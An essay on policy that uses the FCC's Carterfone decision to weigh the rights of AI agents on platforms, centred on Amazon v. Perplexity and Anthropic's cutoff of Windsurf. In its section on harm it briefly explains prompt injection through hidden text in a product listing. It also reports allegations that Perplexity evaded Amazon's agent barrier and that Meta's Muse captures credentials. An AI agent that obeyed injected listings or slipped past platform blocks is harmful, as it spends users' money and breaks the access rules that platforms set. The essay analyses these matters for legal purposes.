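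A common protocol does not require anyone to accept a connection. *Superplatforms are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents* (2025) makes this point by separating technical interoperability from governance, meaning the allocation of access, control, responsibility and user rights. The same gap existed under AT&T's 1969 tariff, which published signal limits and required protective units.

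Some of the most valuable data is the conversations, files and preferences that an assistant accumulates over time. A user who switches to a new assistant has to start without them. FitzGerald proposes a right to export this stored context in standard, human-readable formats. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, already keeps memories and activity logs in readable files on the user's device, and its users can switch to a different foundation model with a one-line command. OpenClaw has had security problems, including malicious add-ons that stole data.

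An export gives the new assistant a copy of the user's stored context from one moment. If assistants opened that context through MCP, a rival could consult the current version with the user's permission, and the user could keep using both assistants. Isobel Moure, Tim O'Reilly and Ilan Strauss make a case for open protocols in *Open Protocols Can Prevent AI Monopolies* (2025). *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) cites them among supporters of neutrality or open access.

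Warner's draft would support part of this idea by having NIST identify or develop open protocols for AI services. But it would not let an agent access anything the user could not. An assistant may store inferences about a person as well as facts the person supplied. If the company does not show those inferences to the user, a rival agent would have no right to see them either.

### Applications that depend on a foundation model

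Windsurf's coding agent, an AI system that writes and reviews software, used a version of Anthropic's Claude by default. In May 2025, the press reported that OpenAI, Anthropic's chief competitor, had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. Less than a month later, according to Ramzanali and Rajan, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would cut off the company's access to Claude models within five days.

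Anthropic's spokesperson said the company needed to save capacity for sustainable partnerships. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also had a competing product, Claude Code. Some Windsurf users left for competitors, but the company survived. OpenAI's purchase fell through, and another AI company, Cognition, acquired Windsurf. By November 2025, its default model was based on Claude.

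Ramzanali and Rajan propose a neutrality rule to prevent such cutoffs. A foundation model company that sells access to outsiders could not discriminate unjustly or unreasonably among similarly situated customers in access, speed, price or quality. The company's own applications and those it had invested in would count as customers. It could still offer different tiers of service and refuse customers for reasons such as illegal activity, fraud or security. They would prefer Congress to enact the rule, because an FTC regulation would face litigation, while antitrust suits would have to proceed company by company.

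They say the rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. That is less certain than they suggest, because Anthropic could have argued that a company about to join OpenAI was not in the same position as its other customers. Many of the disputes the rule is meant to settle would depend on whether a rival's subsidiary counts as an ordinary customer. A shortage of computing capacity could also be a legitimate reason to refuse a customer, and a regulator would need the company's internal data to tell whether the shortage was real.

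Market power is another point of dispute. Ramzanali and Rajan cite an estimate that Anthropic had 40 percent of spending on access to foundation models in 2025, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. Some experts expect this competition to protect customers, because a better model may soon displace the leader. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that a series of temporary monopolies can still do lasting damage when application companies are young and the technology moves fast. Windsurf's experience partly supports their argument, since it lost customers even though other models were available. But its recovery suggests that a company can survive a cutoff.

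Some proposals for AI draw on network neutrality for broadband and the FCC's 1971 decision in its first Computer Inquiry, which dealt with telephone companies and data processing, rather than on Carterfone. Ramzanali and former FCC chairman Tom Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, likewise compare model companies to railroads, telegraphs and telephone companies that had to provide nondiscriminatory access. They would also bar model companies from using customers' data to build copycat products.

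A right to continued model access resembles a common carrier's duty to serve more than the right in Carterfone. Carter's customers already had telephone service, whereas Windsurf needed Anthropic to keep supplying the service. Every request from Windsurf's users ran on computing capacity Anthropic provided, so showing that Windsurf's software was harmless would not have settled whether Anthropic had to sell to it, or at what price. Carterfone offers a narrower parallel, because the FCC also found AT&T's ban discriminatory. A model company that cut off a rival's coding agent while keeping its own running would invite the same complaint.

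## Where does the comparison with the telephone network hold, and where does it fail?

The comparison holds best when a platform forbids a harmless tool that its own customer has chosen. It is weakest on the law, because no US statute gives an online shop's customers the rights that the Communications Act gave telephone subscribers. A lawsuit between Amazon and the AI search company Perplexity illustrates both points.

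### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant, which can find and buy things on Amazon when a user asks. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the browser runs on the user's own computer and loads Amazon's pages as any browser would. The Assistant takes screenshots of those pages, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

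PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* summarises Amazon's complaint. Amazon says it told Perplexity that every AI agent in its store had to act transparently, and that Comet was not permitted there. On August 19, 2025 it put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts. Within 24 hours, according to the complaint, Perplexity released a version that got around it. Amazon complained twice more to Perplexity's chief executive in September and sued in November.

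Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law from 1986. It had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without or beyond its authorization, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. It also brought a similar claim under California law. The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) seemed to help Amazon. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the court let a platform revoke an outside company's access even when users had willingly given that company their passwords.

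Perplexity answered that "the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that the agent on Perplexity's system did the sending and receiving, even if it worked through the user's computer. Perplexity also told the appeals court that Amazon's motive was to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

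In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction that would have kept Comet's agent out of Amazon's store while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit put the order on hold before it was due to take effect on March 17.

On August 4 the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. Judge Milan Smith wrote for the panel that the CFAA applies to a person who gains entry to a computer, and that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user had entered Amazon's computers with the tool's help, while Perplexity had only received screenshots and sent instructions. The California claim failed for the same reason. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) adds that the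 judges worried about exposing ordinary users of agents to criminal liability. Smith also wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The ruling did not give Perplexity a right to connect. The court said it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and it confirmed in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the court did not decide whether Perplexity had authorization, or whether the developer of a different agent could control it closely enough to count as the one gaining access.

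On September 10, the Ninth Circuit refused Amazon's request for a rehearing. On the evening of September 20, Amazon started blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that the complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. So Amazon had lost its injunction under hacking law, but it was still unclear whether it could enforce its terms against outside agents.

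### Legal duty

The best legal argument against the comparison is that the FCC applied a statute in 1968 and has no equivalent statute to apply to Amazon. Because AT&T was a common carrier, the FCC only had to decide whether AT&T's rule was reasonable and even-handed. Amazon is not a common carrier, and antitrust law is a poor substitute. In the leading case, *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a customer of one of Verizon's rivals claimed that Verizon had broken antitrust law by giving competitors poor access to its network. The Supreme Court rejected the claim. Verizon owed its competitors access only because the Telecommunications Act of 1996 required it, and the Court would not turn that duty into a general antitrust duty.

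The best reply is that *Trinko* concerned help for competitors. *Lessons from Telecom Regulation for Tech Competition Policy* (Nuechterlein and Shelanski, 2025) quotes the Court's description of Verizon's network elements as "offered not to consumers but to rivals". A Comet user is already Amazon's customer and may browse and buy there. The Ninth Circuit treated the agent as that customer's instrument, much as the FCC had treated the Carterfone.

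But the FCC struck down AT&T's terms, while the Ninth Circuit left Amazon's in place. Amazon's terms can do much of what AT&T's tariff did, because they bind customers, who can lose their accounts. The Ninth Circuit's ruling also would not benefit every agent. Muse runs in Meta's cloud, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), so Meta might find it harder than Perplexity did to argue that only the user accesses Amazon's computers.

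### Market power

A telephone subscriber who disliked AT&T's tariff in 1968 usually had no other company to turn to, whereas AI customers can choose from several model developers and shoppers from many stores. Jonathan Nuechterlein and Howard Shelanski, both former FCC officials, point out that telephone networks had strong network effects, meaning that each new subscriber made the service more valuable to the others. Around 1900, few households would pay for lines from two unconnected companies, so most joined the larger one. Online, people can easily use rival services side by side (multihoming). Network effects are also weaker for shops than for messaging, because a shopper gains less from other people using the same shop.

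They cite a different FCC precedent. When AOL merged with Time Warner in 2001, the FCC required AOL to make its instant messaging work with other services. The agency dropped the condition in 2003, partly because many people were willing to use several messaging services at once.

Nuechterlein and Shelanski concede that easy switching does not guarantee competition. A federal court found in 2024 that few people leave Google's search engine, although switching to a rival is easy. Nuechterlein and Shelanski also do not resolve the problem an agent's maker faces if every large store admits only its own agent. A choice of stores helps a customer whose agent is allowed at one of them, but it does little for a maker shut out of all the large ones. Noam made the same point about mobile carriers in 2001.

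AI developers may not stay evenly matched. In his 2024 symposium essay *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?*, David Lawrence, then policy director of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggests that popular models may learn from their users, improve faster and so attract more users. He also notes that mobile telephony supports several national networks despite enormous fixed costs. The argument from Carterfone is therefore stronger against a platform that customers cannot easily avoid than against AI companies in general.

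### Harm

A laboratory can measure a telephone's voltage and signal power at the plug, and another unit of the same model should behave the same way. An agent may take different steps on two identical requests, and its developer can change the underlying model overnight. Passing a test is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave later. An agent can also mistake text on a page for an instruction, so a dishonest seller could hide a sentence in a product listing telling agents to buy that product, an attack known as prompt injection. Security failures have already occurred, as with OpenClaw.

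In its request for a rehearing, Amazon argued that website owners are best placed to guard against rogue actions by "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents" (quoted in MLex, 2026). AT&T had similarly argued that it needed control because it was responsible for the whole telephone system. Amazon's argument is stronger, because an AI agent is harder to predict than a handset cradle.

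An agent that buys the wrong kettle mainly harms its own user, and the telephone rules did not cover that kind of harm. An agent working within one customer's account should not be able to access more than the customer can. But fraud, disputed orders and leaked passwords can harm Amazon or other people.

Amazon's complaints about Muse are more specific and easier to check. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself, appears to capture and store customers' credentials, and scrapes account data. Meta said at launch that Muse can use a password without seeing it. An outside audit could settle much of that disagreement.

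Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on the ruling alongside McCarthy, thinks website operators need legal power to fend off hostile attacks but will invoke it too broadly. A sensible rule would therefore let a platform suspend an agent quickly but require the platform to justify the suspension afterwards, as Part 68 does for telephones. The unpredictability of agents is a good reason to doubt that certifying them once is enough, but a much weaker reason to permanently ban agents that have caused no trouble.

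### Interfaces that keep changing

In 1968 the FCC said that when standards changed, owners of outdated devices must rebuild or retire them. That was tolerable when standards changed slowly. Lawrence contrasts telephone networks, which get a major upgrade once or twice a decade, with OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 in five years. A website can change several times in a week, and a platform could make outside agents hard to keep working by making constant small changes and calling each one an improvement.

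Software also adapts faster than hardware. According to Amazon, Perplexity got past the August 2025 barrier in less than a day. Comet reads the same pages as human shoppers, so it can probably handle a redesign that they can handle. Agents that use a separate technical interface depend much more on advance notice of changes, which is why the AI AGENT Act would require it.

Lawrence credits Carterfone and later policy with leading to the standard telephone jack, which let manufacturers build on AT&T's network without the company's help. He applies this lesson to AI, suggesting that standard interfaces might promote competition among applications even if a few companies control the foundation models.

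However, a mandatory interface can slow its owner's product development. According to Nuechterlein and Shelanski, the FCC thought the condition on AOL may have deterred the company from launching more advanced messaging features. The FCC's 1968 approach therefore needs only a modest adjustment for software, such as the AI AGENT Act's limits on changes that shut out AI agents.

### Server load and lost advertising

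Agents can cost a platform money by loading far more pages than a person would and by ignoring the advertisements. The AI AGENT Act already contains a fairly simple answer to the first problem, which is to limit heavy use or charge for it.

Advertising is harder because so much money is involved. TechSpot puts Amazon's advertising revenue at $68 billion in 2025, around 10 percent of its total revenue. Sellers pay for prominent positions because people look at them, but an agent comparing prices may ignore them. Perplexity replied that "easier shopping means more transactions and happier customers" (Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*, 2025). Even if that is true, Amazon would be worse off if the extra sales earned it less than it lost in advertising.

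Pattison and colleagues reply that people can already block advertisements. This is persuasive in principle, but somebody would have to make up the lost revenue, as with the old subsidy from telephone equipment. Amazon could do this more easily than the telephone companies could, because it can raise seller fees or delivery charges without asking a regulator. Shoppers who never use an agent might then pay more. Lost advertising revenue is a real cost, but it is not harm in the sense of Carterfone, which was about the operation of the network and its usefulness to others.

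### Applying the Carterfone test to Amazon

The 1968 rule does not bind Amazon, so this comparison is hypothetical. It assumes that Amazon had a common carrier's duties and had to justify excluding Comet and Muse to the FCC of that era.

The Commission would first ask whether the ban covered harmless agents as well as harmful ones. Muse's users saw a notice that access by "an unauthorized AI agent" violated Amazon's conditions. An Amazon spokesperson said that outside shopping services should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". On that view, a safe agent still needs Amazon's consent, just as a harmless device needed AT&T's. Amazon could cite its demand for transparency as evidence of a narrower policy. That would help if Amazon let in any agent that met its conditions, but the spokesperson claimed the right to refuse such an agent anyway, so the ban would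 probably fail at this step.

Amazon's own assistant, Rufus, would weaken its position under Carterfone, because the FCC found AT&T's tariff discriminatory partly on the ground that AT&T approved its own interconnecting devices. Rufus recommends products and manages shopping carts. Amazon told the district court that its agent differs from Perplexity's, according to Mealey's *Amazon, Perplexity Wage Battle Over Importance Of Agentic AI Shopping Bots* (2026). One plausible difference is that a customer who uses Rufus does not have to trust a second company with an Amazon account. That could justify stricter security checks for outside agents, but it would hardly justify excluding them completely.

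Amazon would have to prove harm, and a general warning about rogue agents would not be enough. It persuaded the district court that it met the CFAA's $5,000 threshold, but that law lets a company count the cost of responding to an intrusion. Money spent on keeping an agent out is weak evidence of what the agent would do if Amazon let it in. The allegations about passwords and scraped data are more relevant. If Amazon proved them, it would be justified in excluding that agent until its maker fixed the fault.

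Finally, the Commission would ask whether reasonable standards could protect the store without a ban. Amazon could require agents to identify themselves, to replace stored passwords with limited logins that customers can cancel, and to stay within a limit on how often they send requests. These rules would address most of Amazon's stated objections, but they would not stop every prompt injection attack, so Amazon would still need the power to cut off an agent that misbehaved.

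Identification works only if Amazon's right to refuse agents is limited, because an agent's maker has a reason to hide it as long as Amazon may turn away any agent it recognises. Carter could complain to the FCC, but no regulator had the power to order Amazon to admit Perplexity's Comet. This would not excuse Perplexity if it evaded the barrier. Under the telephone rules, the maker of a device could challenge a standard but could not ignore it. Applying those rules to Amazon would probably end its general ban but leave it a good deal of control over how agents behave.

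### What the telecom scholars conclude

Nuechterlein and Shelanski, who are more sceptical, mainly examine three other telephone remedies. They judge number portability a clear success and think that forcing telephone networks to exchange calls was plainly right. They criticise the 1996 Act, which let new companies lease parts of the incumbents' networks at low regulated rates. The FCC wrote expansive leasing rules in 1996, 1999 and 2003, and the courts repeatedly found that the agency had not justified the rules' costs. Competition eventually came from mobile and cable companies that had built their own networks. The share of American households with a landline fell from nearly 100 percent in 1996 to about a quarter.

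They therefore conclude that regulators should be very cautious about making technology companies share data or other assets, and should weigh interoperability rules market by market. Their warning applies most directly to proposals for guaranteed access to a rival's foundation model, because an application company would then depend on capacity that the rival owns. Even so, it fits these proposals only loosely, since Ramzanali and Rajan propose equal treatment rather than low regulated prices. The warning applies less to a shopper's agent, which uses a store already open to the shopper.

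Lawrence is more optimistic about opening the edges of a network. He reports that the number of telephone equipment firms nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972, and that the share of equipment the local Bell companies bought from Western Electric fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986. Neither figure isolates the effect of Carterfone, because the first period began before the decision and ended before customers could freely connect their own equipment, and the fall in Western Electric's share followed the breakup of the Bell System. He also credits open attachment with producing the modem, although AT&T was selling one in 1959.

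Lawrence himself calls the analogy "highly imperfect". A telephone network carries what its users say, while an AI model generates its own answers. He largely agrees with the sceptics about shared facilities, since he attributes routine upgrades to competition between network operators rather than to rules that made them share their networks.
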